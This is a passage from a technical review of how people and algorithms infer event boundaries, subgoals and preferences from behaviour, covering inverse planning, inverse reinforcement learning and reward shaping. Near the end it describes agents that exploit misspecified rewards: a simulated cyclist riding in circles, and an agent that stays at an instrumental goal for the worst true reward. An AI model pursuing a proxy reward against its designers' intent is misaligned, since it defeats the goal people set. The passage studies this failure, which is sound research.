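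The most informative experiment put the two cues in conflict by playing the sound after a part-action. Participants correctly identified the part-action as the most likely cause and rated it about as coherent as the true actions. They also rated the true actions as more likely causes than the other sequences that weren't followed by the sound. Separate processes would not produce this pattern. A process that tracked only transition probabilities would not be affected by the sound, and one that tracked only causes would not distinguish among the sequences without it.

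### Error or uncertainty?

The bottle videos cannot show whether boundaries come from prediction error or from uncertainty beforehand. When an action ends, the viewer does not know which of three motions will follow, and whichever one does is somewhat surprising. Both quantities can be measured in bits. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the viewer gave to what happened, and uncertainty is the surprise the viewer should expect on average:

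| Viewer's prediction | Uncertainty beforehand | Surprise afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain, and correct | 0 | 0 |
| Three equally likely motions | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 90% sure of one of two motions, and correct | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 90% sure of one of two motions, and wrong | 0.47 | 3.32 |

The two accounts differ in the last row. If someone flips a light switch and the bulb blows, a viewer who segments by error should perceive a boundary, but one who segments by uncertainty should not.

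Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts using recordings of everyday activities such as making breakfast. Their model has a library of small neural networks, one for each kind of event it has learned, and uses the active network to predict the scene a third of a second ahead. A boundary occurs when the model switches networks. One version checks whether to switch when its prediction is far from what happens. Another checks when its prediction is uncertain, which the researchers measured by randomly disabling parts of the network and seeing how much the predictions varied.

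After 18 hours of training, the uncertainty version agreed with human viewers better than the error version did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the typical agreement between one viewer and the group, the uncertainty version scored 0.46 and the error version 0.32. The models never received human boundaries as feedback, but the researchers tuned them to produce about as many boundaries as people did. The uncertainty version still agreed better with viewers when both versions used the same settings.

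The group's 2026 study suggests that both signals matter. Nguyen and colleagues used the two models' boundaries together to predict where 30 viewers would place theirs, and each model improved the prediction beyond what the other provided. Brain scans of 45 other people who watched the same videos also showed partly different patterns of activity around the two kinds of boundary.

Together the models explained about 20% of the variation in human boundaries. The researchers compare this with a maximum of 36%, apparently by squaring the reliability of 0.6, which would mean the models explained more than half of the explainable variation. But if 0.6 is the correlation between two independent measurements, a perfect model could explain 60% of the variation, and these models explained a third of that.

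*Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025) cites a third candidate from Kumar and colleagues, who found that Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries better than ordinary surprise or uncertainty. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the viewer's expectations. If a cook drops a spoon and picks it up again, the drop is unexpected but barely changes what the viewer expects next.

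Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, question whether event boundaries require failed predictions. They showed people series of pictures and later asked which of two pictures had come first. People tend to remember the order less well when the pictures come from different events, so a drop in accuracy suggests a boundary.

| What changed in the series | Accuracy within an event | Accuracy across events |
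| --- | --- | --- |
| One odd picture every six | 68% | 64% |
| New task and reward every six pictures | 70% | 58% |
| New category and task, without warning | 67% | 56% |
| New category and task, with a countdown | 68% | 56% |

In this comparison, a lasting change of context had a large effect and an isolated surprise had little. Using a countdown to let people know when the change would come made no difference. This is good evidence that an expected change can divide memories, but weaker evidence about the button-press task, because people may perceive a boundary without remembering the surrounding events separately, or the reverse.

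### Language models as viewers

Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to copy stories and start a new line whenever a new event began. It divided the seven-and-a-half-minute story into 23 events, close to the 19 or 20 boundaries people agreed on. Across the three stories they tested, its boundaries were, on average, closer to the human consensus than an individual person's were.

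Part of this advantage may come from how many boundaries the model marks. A listener who marks 86 boundaries in the short story must disagree with a 19-boundary consensus in at least 67 places, even if each choice is sensible. A listener who marks three must miss at least 16. A model that marks a moderate number avoids both kinds of forced disagreement.

GPT-3 was less human-like in the longer stories. It divided one into 88 events, where the human consensus had 43 boundaries, and another into 139, where the consensus had 30. The model's probability of starting a new line correlated with the share of people who pressed the key, but the highest correlation was 0.37. These results show that a language model can partly substitute for a panel of annotators, but they provide little evidence about how people segment and none about whether the panel is right.

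### Inferring subgoals from efficient plans

A viewer who detects every boundary may still not know what the actor is trying to achieve. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) proposes that people infer subgoals by inverse planning, which means they assume that the actor plans fairly efficiently and then look for the subgoals that would make the observed path a sensible choice.

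Let s be the path and g an ordered list of subgoals. If the path reaches all of them in order, its probability is

$$P(s \mid g) = \prod_{m} \prod_{t=b_{m-1}}^{b_m-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, g_m)$$

where stage m runs from step b with subscript m − 1 until the actor reaches subgoal gₘ. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each move. If the path does not reach every subgoal in order, its probability is zero. In the corridor, the list "cell 5, then cell 1" divides the walk into two moves and four. The reverse list is impossible, because the walker never returns to cell 5.

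Paths to the same destination can have different lists of subgoals. A warehouse worker might need items 2 and 8 for one delivery and item 5 for the next. Nakahashi and colleagues use a Dirichlet process to group whole paths, and the paths in each group share a list. The Dirichlet process is the prior behind the Chinese restaurant process, which BNIRL uses to group single moves. With the concentration parameter α set to 0.015, eight paths have a 96% prior probability of sharing a single list, so the model adds another only when there is good evidence for it.

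### The warehouse experiment

Nakahashi and colleagues tested the model on 29 adults, using a warehouse map with three destinations and nine items in three rows. A worker had to deliver one to three listed items, with at most one from each row, and could pick up other items only if this added no steps. Participants first practiced a job. For each of 22 more jobs, they saw eight paths and inferred how many lists the job had and which items were on each.

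The researchers compared the share of participants who chose each list with the probability that each model gave it:

| Model | How it identifies lists | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | infers lists that several paths may share | 0.973 |
| Independent | makes the same inference for each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | assumes that every item on a path was intended | 0.495 |
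| Logical possibility | counts how many paths include the listed items | 0.267 |

A correlation of 0.973 is easier to reach than it looks, because most of the 63 possible lists are easy to rule out for any given job. But the other models had the same advantage and did much worse, which is strong evidence that people combined information across paths and allowed for items that a worker just happened to pass.

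The participants had learned the rule against extra steps before they judged anyone else's path, so their judgments are weaker evidence that people assume efficiency when nobody has suggested it.

### Detours and coincidences

A detour is strong evidence for a subgoal because an efficient worker would not otherwise make it. In the model, a worker loses 2 points for each step, so a sideways move that adds two steps to the trip loses 4 points. With β = 6, such a move is about 26 billion (e²⁴) times less probable than a move along the shortest route, unless a subgoal explains it. People may not expect workers to be that reliable, but even with β = 1 the factor is about 55.

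In one job, all eight paths included item 5, and workers consistently took detours to reach it. Every path also passed other items. Participants and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5, whereas the other models inferred more lists than necessary.

An observer can infer a subgoal from repeated trips even if the worker never takes a detour. Suppose two routes are equally short and only one passes item 1. A worker with no interest in the item would take that route half the time, so a single trip past it favors a subgoal there by a factor of only 2. Eight trips out of eight favor it by a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

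This calculation assumes that an uninterested worker makes a new choice on every trip. A worker with a habit of turning left would also pass item 1 eight times, so the evidence is stronger when the trips begin in different places.

Another job in the experiment had two lists, one containing only item 1 and the other only item 3. Every path was an efficient route to the destination even without a list, yet people and the full model inferred both lists correctly. The researchers wrote the lists, so they could check these inferences directly. The correlation of 0.973 measures only how well the model matches people, so it doesn't show how often either is right.

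### Using the subgoals to help

Nakahashi and colleagues then used the model in a simulation with two agents, a Worker and a Helper. The Helper first learns the item lists from earlier paths. It then watches the start of a new trip and estimates the probability that the Worker needs each item in the third row. If one probability is high enough, the Helper announces that item and fetches it, and the Worker plans a new route without it. Otherwise the Helper does nothing.

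The Worker earned 100 points for completing a delivery and lost 2 for each step. A Helper that used the full model generally saved the Worker more points than a Helper that used any of the three alternatives. With only a few earlier paths, it did almost as well as a Helper that knew the true lists. Its performance also varied less from one set of earlier paths to another, which matters because unreliable help can be frustrating.

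Unlike the button-press task, this simulation rewards correct inferences about the Worker, since fetching an unneeded item saves no steps. But the simulated Workers always took the best route to the items on their lists. A person who wandered or changed plans halfway would be harder to help, because the Helper could mistake an aimless detour for a subgoal.

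## Whether an inferred decomposition matches the demonstrator's intentions

A decomposition can predict what a demonstrator does, help a learner do the same task, or describe the plan the demonstrator had in mind. Most of the evidence so far concerns prediction and usefulness, and neither shows what the demonstrator planned. For example, the subgoal model of Šošić and colleagues predicted actions better than competing models even on tasks with densely spread rewards, where its assumption that the demonstrator heads for one subgoal at a time was false.

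### Identical data from different intentions

Suppose someone comes back to the same junction again and again, and turns left or right at random with equal chance. One model has a single option that tosses a coin. Another has two options, "always left" and "always right", and draws a new one at every step. In the second model, the probability of a left turn is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

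Both models give every sequence of twenty turns the same probability, about one in a million. A longer recording wouldn't help distinguish them, because they agree on the probability of every sequence, whatever its length. A prior that favors fewer options would select the single coin-tosser, but that preference would come from the prior rather than the data.

The models predict different data if intentions persist. If the walker redraws the option on only a tenth of steps, successive turns match 95% of the time instead of 50%, and twenty turns would usually be enough to rule out the coin-flip model. But a walker with no lasting intention who repeats the last turn 95% of the time out of habit would produce exactly the same data as the walker with two persistent options.

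Methods that match occupancy measures face a further ambiguity, because these measures don't capture order. A walker who starts on a random side and then strictly alternates has the same occupancy measure as the coin-tosser, although anyone watching could tell them apart. Seo and Unhelkar acknowledge that several intention models can share one occupancy measure over states and actions. IDIL is therefore designed to match intentions too, but a recording of states and actions doesn't include intentions.

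### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

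For any reward at all, some planner makes the pair compatible. That is unsurprising, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this remedy fails, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Here are three of them, applied to the corridor walk (with the extra bit of memory that turns the walk into a fixed policy):

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the walker |
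| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the observed moves whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed move, 0 for others | wants to make exactly these moves |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed move, 0 for others | hates these moves and always chooses the worst |

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function determines the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to write down and the instructions for building an absurd pair from it take another 50. The absurd pair then needs at most about 1,050 bits, while a realistic pair also has to specify what the person forgets, misjudges and regrets.

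Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. The moves of a walker who wants to reach cell 5 and plans well also fit a walker who wants to avoid cell 5 and plans as badly as possible. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only a couple of minus signs.

The proofs assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more recordings of the same behavior would not help. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. I put more weight on the mirror-image result because it doesn't depend on that claim.

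The result applies only if the planner is completely unrestricted, and the methods in the preceding sections restrict it. The Boltzmann rule excludes the walker who wants nothing and the walker who always chooses the worst move. Restricting each reward to a single state, as BNIRL does, also excludes the walker who wants only to make these moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions and stress that observation alone cannot justify them. They add that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share such assumptions.

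They see "no reason for despair", since many assumptions lie between near-perfect rationality and simplicity alone. They discuss treating many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited thinking time, although they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. Another possibility is to learn the link between behavior and goals from labeled examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats behavior as an indication of what someone intends, not necessarily as an attempt to carry it out. If people who want a cup often knock it over, a model trained on labeled recordings can learn that knocking over a cup is a sign of wanting it. This approach relies on the labels, instead of an assumption about rationality, to connect behavior to goals, so the labels have to be correct.

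### How people divide a route

Evidence about how people plan could justify better assumptions. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best division of a task as the one that makes the solutions to a whole set of tasks easiest to specify. This division also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find a solution by trial and error.

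As with the repeated corridor crossings, the saving comes from reuse. If twenty trips to different places all start by crossing the same room to its door, a routine for reaching the door only has to be specified once.

In the first of four experiments, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map, only by learning which locations were next to each other. Each location had three neighbors, and the town consisted of two clusters joined by a single link. When participants chose a place for a bus stop to speed up later deliveries, they picked the two locations at the link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

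This experiment specifically asked about a bus stop, so it doesn't show that people would divide the town that way unprompted. The next two experiments didn't mention a bus stop. In one, ten people who had to name locations on the shortest route tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people were quicker to judge whether a location was on the route if it was at the boundary between clusters.

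The fourth experiment used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and 7 mostly chose the solution with two. This supports the theory, but a split at least that favorable would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

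### The cost of planning

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals to save thinking. In their model, the value of a plan is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\text{steps taken} + \text{time spent planning}]$$

Suppose the post office is six steps away, with three choices at each step, and planning means checking every sequence of moves. Planning the whole trip at once takes 3⁶ = 729 checks. If a familiar café is halfway, planning each half separately takes 27 + 27 = 54. If the café is instead off the direct route, four steps from each end, the trip is two steps longer and planning takes 81 + 81 = 162 checks. If a check takes as much effort as a step, the total effort is 735 without the café, 60 with the café halfway and 170 with the café off the route.

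The best subgoals depend on how someone searches. Correa and colleagues compared several search methods, including iterative deepening, which tries all short paths before longer ones, and breadth-first search, which spreads outward and visits each location once. A subgoal at the midpoint sped up both but slowed down a random search, because a random search often reaches the goal without passing the midpoint.

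Correa and colleagues tested the theory on 806 people, using 30 networks of eight locations each, drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. Participants practiced getting from one location to another, seeing only the links from their current location. They were then asked which location they would set as a subgoal for a given trip, which one they would visit along the way, and which one they would choose for instant teleportation. Across locations, answers to the first two questions had a correlation of 0.98, but the teleportation answers had a correlation of only 0.58 with each of them.

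This table shows how much better each model predicted the answers than random guessing did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher is better, but only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Subgoal | Along the way | Teleportation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
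| Solway and colleagues' optimal hierarchy | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Clusters of closely linked locations | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of earlier visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Cutting the network in two (QCut) | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

The cluster model comes from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*. Betweenness, the measure that Şimşek and Barto used to find doorways, did best on all three questions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for minimizing the computation needed for planning, since both criteria usually favor the same locations. But people are unlikely to calculate betweenness exactly, because that requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations, and how they approximate it is unknown.

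### Where bottleneck models fail

When a network has one obvious bottleneck, nearly every theory predicts that people will use it, so Solway and colleagues' towns could not distinguish between the theories, but randomly drawn networks can. Where there was no clear bottleneck, people tended to choose locations close to many others. Betweenness predicts this, but methods that look for a boundary between two regions often don't. QCut's fitted weight was slightly negative for the first two questions, so people were slightly less likely to choose the locations it favored.

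Bottleneck models also cannot predict errands, such as a courier's delivery to the third house on a side street or the corridor walker's two goals.

People's routes may reveal little about the subgoals they report, even when a model predicts those reports. Correa and colleagues looked at trips with several equally short routes and checked whether people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named. They had done so 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among the shortest routes. Correa and colleagues regard this as a strong connection. It is statistically reliable, but it is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The agreement may be this low partly because people answered the questions minutes after the trips, when they knew the network better. Even so, the routes alone would have given an observer very little evidence about the subgoals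 people named.

### Different programs for the same moves

A later experiment made people's hierarchies visible by having them write programs. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) used Lightbot, a task that *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) adapted from a game that teaches children to program. Players direct a robot to switch on lights and can define and reuse subroutines. The analysis covered 171 people with little or no programming experience, each given ten puzzles.

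People wrote different programs that made the robot do exactly the same thing, so nobody watching the robot could have told which program was running. In one puzzle, the most common program called a single subroutine three times. Two of those calls came just after a left turn, so a few people combined the turn and the call into a second subroutine. Both programs had the same number of instructions.

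Participants earned more for shorter programs, yet in another puzzle the most common program was longer than a rarer one that produced identical moves. A preference for reusing subroutines explained the programs better than a preference for short programs. In the reuse model, each use of a subroutine makes people more likely to use it again, just as BNIRL's prior favors subgoals that already account for more observations. The reuse model scored 26,987 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, compared with 33,582 for a preference for short programs and 31,769 for a preference for few robot actions. Adding a preference for few robot actions improved the reuse model's score to 25,680, the best of any model, and the short-program model's score to 30,549. Segmentation methods that look for the shortest description may therefore find a different hierarchy from the one a person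 would choose.

Before fitting the models, the researchers tidied the programs, which changed 52% of them. One of the changes was to replace any subroutine that a program called only once with the instructions inside it. Such a subroutine saves no instructions, but someone may use it to mark off a stage of the task, so tidying could remove some of the structure being studied. The researchers report that the model comparison gave similar results when they controlled for this. They also caution that the programs people submit may differ from the plans in their heads.

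### Asking the demonstrator

Outside such experiments, an observer needs other evidence of the demonstrator's plan. Agreement among onlookers isn't enough, because viewers of the bottle videos found meaning in sequences that nobody had planned, and surgical annotators often disagree about which gesture the surgeon is making.

Researchers can instead ask the demonstrator, but asking before a trip may lead them to go to the subgoal they name, which is why Correa and colleagues asked afterward. Asking afterward relies on memory, and people may describe their reasons as neater than they were.

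In *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), forty people reported their intentions while working with a simulated robot teammate, either moving boxes to a truck or rescuing flood victims. They clicked on their intended destination whenever it changed, and a prompt appeared if they hadn't reported one for five steps. After each trial, they watched a replay and corrected any mistakes in their reports. These reports are much closer to a record of intentions than labels researchers assign from video. However, participants could pick up a box or rescue someone only at the destination they had reported, so their reports and behavior could not disagree at those moments.

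The researchers trained a model on all the recordings and 30% of these labels, then gave it an intention and checked whether it completed the matching subtask within 20 steps. It did so 79% of the time for the boxes and 58% for the flood. This shows that the model can act on an intention, but not that it can recognize one. IDIL's errors on its box tasks showed that recognition can be hard even with some labels. Seo and colleagues note that a person carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, whereas someone empty-handed could be heading for any box.

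They then used the model to coach 30 new participants, pausing the task when the human and the robot seemed to have incompatible plans. Scores averaged 90.8 on the box task, compared with 78.6 for 30 people without coaching. But the coach also recommended the best plan, and that advice might have helped even if it came at random moments. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the inferred intentions were right.

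A system can limit its questions to those that affect what it should do. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) tracks which bottleneck states are known to be among a person's unstated subgoals and which are known not to be. It also looks for the largest sets of candidate subgoals that one policy can satisfy together. If one policy can satisfy all the candidates, the system does not need to ask.

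### Pauses and glances

Pauses can provide evidence of a demonstrator's subgoals without anyone having to ask about them. In the 2023 experiment, people responded more slowly at the subgoals they later named and at those the models predicted, which suggests they stopped there to plan the next part. But the researchers had not designed the experiment to study response times or preregistered this analysis. Their theory also makes no prediction about when people plan, since someone could work out the whole route before setting off.

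Eye movements could in principle reveal a subgoal before the person reaches it. A courier who means to stop at a café will probably look for it on the way. But people also look at landmarks and obstacles, so a glance is better evidence when the competing explanations of the person's behavior predict that they will look in different places.

### Blocking the route

Changing the environment can distinguish between explanations that fit every ordinary recording equally well. Suppose a courier walks to a flat every day and passes a café. Either the courier has an errand at the café, or the café is simply on the shortest route. At the last junction, the café is one block ahead and the flat is one block beyond it, so both explanations predict that the courier will go straight on, and recording a hundred such trips wouldn't change the odds between them.

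Now roadworks close the street ahead. The courier can turn back or turn right:

| Next move | Blocks to the café | Blocks to the flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn back | 4 | 5 |
| Turn right | 5 | 4 |

A courier with an errand at the café should turn back, and one who only wants to reach the flat should turn right. If couriers make the better move 90% of the time, turning back favors the errand explanation by 9 to 1. A second such choice, at an independent closure, would raise the ratio to 81 to 1.

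Turning right is harder to interpret. It suggests that the courier had no errand at the café, but the café could still have been a subgoal in Correa and colleagues' sense, a familiar place that made the route easier to plan. The courier would have no reason to detour to such a place once the street is closed. To tell whether the courier uses the café to plan the route or merely passes it, an observer would need to ask the courier or look for signs of planning there on ordinary days.

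A complementary test is to make the subgoal unnecessary. If a new footpath leads from the junction straight to the flat, a courier with an errand at the café will still go there. A courier who used the café as a planning aid might also keep going there until the new path becomes familiar, so the test is more informative after some practice.

A new layout can also show what a subgoal refers to. The original corridor ends on the right at cell 5. If it is extended by two cells, a walker whose subgoal was cell 5 should still turn around there, while one whose subgoal was the end of the corridor should continue to cell 7.

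All these tests assume that the demonstrator knows about the change and plans fairly sensibly. A courier who hasn't heard about the footpath will ignore it whatever their goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner could explain any turn.

### When the demonstrator's plan is not needed

For imitation, a decomposition can be useful even if the demonstrator never had it in mind. Harvey and colleagues found skills that helped an agent learn. Their experiment didn't depend on any person's intentions, because a search algorithm produced the Craftax demonstrations and a trained neural network produced the Minecraft ones.

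The demonstrator's subgoals may be wrong for the learner. Solway and colleagues simulated an agent learning to cross four connected rooms. It learned much faster when given routines for reaching the doorways, but routines for reaching certain corners made it learn more slowly than an agent with no routines. Which routines help depends on the tasks the learner will face and on how it plans. A robot that can compute the whole route in a millisecond gains little from using a café as a subgoal, even if doing so helps a person plan.

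That reply works only when the learner already knows the task. A delivery robot trained on the courier's ordinary trips would reach the flat reliably under either explanation of the café. But on the day of the roadworks, it would need to know whether there was an errand to run at the café.

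## Telling means from ends when inferring values

A commuter may take a taxi to work every morning without enjoying taxis. Taxis have always been reliable, so the commuter has never thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to show how ordinary IRL can mistake a habit for a preference. Ordinary IRL assumes that people compare every available way of reaching a goal. Under that assumption, passing up the bicycle once could be a mistake, but passing it up a hundred times is best explained by the commuter liking taxi rides. An assistant that relied on this conclusion might book taxi rides for the commuter to enjoy on weekends.

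### Habit or taste?

Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL), assumes that people choose among familiar options as well as single actions, and that they choose by the Boltzmann rule. A familiar option can be better than a shorter route that the person would have to work out step by step, because each choice is another chance to make a mistake.

The observer sees the actions but not the options, so BIHRL adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences o that could have produced those actions:

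$$P(\text{actions} \mid R) = \sum_{o} P(\text{actions} \mid o) \prod_k \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_k,o_k,R)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta Q(s_k,o',R)}}$$

Here sₖ is the state in which the person picks option oₖ.

Suppose a taxi driver has to drop a passenger one block east, and the driver's workplace is two blocks east. The driver goes two blocks east and then one block back. If the driver makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at each step, a model without options assigns this route a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. To raise that probability, ordinary IRL would have to infer that the driver gets some reward for visiting the workplace.

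In BIHRL, the driver can also choose "drive to work" as a single option. Suppose the driver chooses it at the start with probability 0.3, and chooses to go one block east with probability 0.6. At the passenger's destination, both would be mistakes, with probability 0.05 each. Three option sequences fit the route:

| Options chosen | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| drive to work, one block west | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
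| one block east, one block east, one block west | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.027 |
| one block east, drive to work, one block west | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.027 |

The total is 0.324, four times the figure without options, and the driver needs no special liking for the workplace.

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. The driver lost one point per move, except when entering certain penalty-free cells (at most five), and the learner had to infer which cells these were. There are 68,406 possible sets of penalty-free cells. The paper gives a figure of about 6.7 million, apparently because it counts different orderings of the same cells as separate sets. The driver had options for reaching cells next to the landmarks where passengers got on and off, so the routes were sensible but not always the shortest.

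After five trips, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 without being given the driver's options, while standard Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. In a related test, the standard method gave the true reward a lower probability as more trips were added. These tests favor BIHRL because the simulated driver planned exactly as BIHRL assumes.

Cundy and Filan tested their model on Wikispeedia, an online game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game assigns the target, so researchers know the player's goal. The model had options for reaching the most frequently visited pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", and fitted the games best with about 150 of these options. Cundy and Filan then used the first few clicks to distinguish the real target from another page equally far away. Average accuracy was 62% without options and 66%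 with them, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a modest gain, and an earlier method with hand-designed features did better. Because the test assumed that players wanted only to reach a target page, it doesn't show whether BIHRL can tell someone who enjoys reading about Europe from someone who visits the page only to get to another one.

BIHRL also takes a lot of computation. If options from n other states can lead to each of m places, there can be nᵐ option sequences. With ten starting states, three destinations give 1,000 sequences and ten give ten billion. Cundy and Filan list them all, but this part of the computation is avoidable. The next option depends only on the current state, so a forward pass like DDO's could sum over the sequences one step at a time.

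The problem is harder when the options are unknown, because each possible set of options requires its own Q-values. The taxi test allowed at most three options from a list of 16, which makes 697 possible sets. With 150 candidates and no limit on the size of a set, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible sets.

### Ninety-nine boring days

A learner can also mistake a means for an end because the end is rare in the data. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal can predict every day, but if it makes two small errors, it scores lower than the first model.

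The same thing can happen when models give probabilities. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives the person's actual behavior a probability of 0.95 on each of the first 99 days and 0.05 on the last. A goal model that gives 0.95 every day makes the full 100 days of behavior 19 times as likely. But if the goal model is slightly wrong about the daily routine and gives 0.92 every day, it makes that behavior only 0.77 times as likely as the other model does, even though the other model is wrong about the last day, the only one that mattered.

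The last day is often missing from the data. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies usually have short records of many people instead of a long record of one person. Even long records have systematic gaps. A website may log a student reading course notes most evenings, but it is less likely to record the exam or the internship that follows.

Someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a detailed record may reveal the goal. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not guaranteed. They cite a counterexample from the history of language modeling, in which models based on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100, and focusing on getting those right.

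### A bonus that cancels out

Within one environment, even unlimited error-free data may not reveal whether the demonstrator values progress or only the result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward without changing the best behavior. Their answer was a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

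where Φ, called the potential, can assign any number to each state. Adding such a bonus is known as potential-based shaping.

Suppose a walker in the corridor goes from cell 1 to cell 5, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 1 in cell 3 and 0 everywhere else. Entering cell 3 then adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 1. The walker enters on the second step, where the discounted bonus is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and leaves on the third, where the discounted penalty is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the two cancel. Going back for another bonus gains nothing, because the walker has to leave again. Waiting in cell 3 subtracts 0.1 per step, which gradually uses up the bonus.

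*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, gives a short proof that the bonus lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action therefore stays the best. The Boltzmann rule depends only on differences between Q-values, so the action probabilities stay the same too. A walker who receives the bonus and one who doesn't are equally likely to produce any given recording, whether or not they make mistakes.

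Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Klassen cites a well-known failure from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. A reward based on a potential would have subtracted as much for riding away as it added for riding back.

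This gives designers a safe way to use inferred subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each time the agent collected a flag, the potential rose by a fifth of the route's estimated length. This encouraged progress without making any flag worth revisiting.

The guarantee depends on attaching the bonus to the change of state. If a learner instead records a reward of 0.9 for "going right in cell 2", this makes no difference as long as going right leads to cell 3. But if someone blocks the passage between the two cells, the walker still earns 0.9 on every step by pushing against the barrier, and never receives the penalty for leaving cell 3.

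### When a means becomes a trap

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly an agent can behave when its reward function treats a means as partly an end. They compare the true reward r with the value V*, which measures how much future reward a state leads to, relative to the long-run average under the best policy. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

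$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\delta)\, r(s) + \delta\, V_*(s)$$

for some positive c, some constant k and some δ greater than 0 and at most 1. The degree of conflation is δ. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for reliability in the choice rule.) The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

Their example has three states, and the agent can move or stay:

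| State | True reward | Result of moving | Result of staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε | remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | reaches the terminal goal | remains |
| Terminal goal | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, and no policy does better.

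A learned reward might give the instrumental goal 1 instead of −1 and be otherwise correct. Under that reward, always moving earns 21 every 102 steps, or 0.206 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

The next table shows how much conflation this takes, with rewards measured relative to the common state.

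| Degree of conflation | Learned reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step for always moving | True reward per step of the policy that looks best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | −1 |

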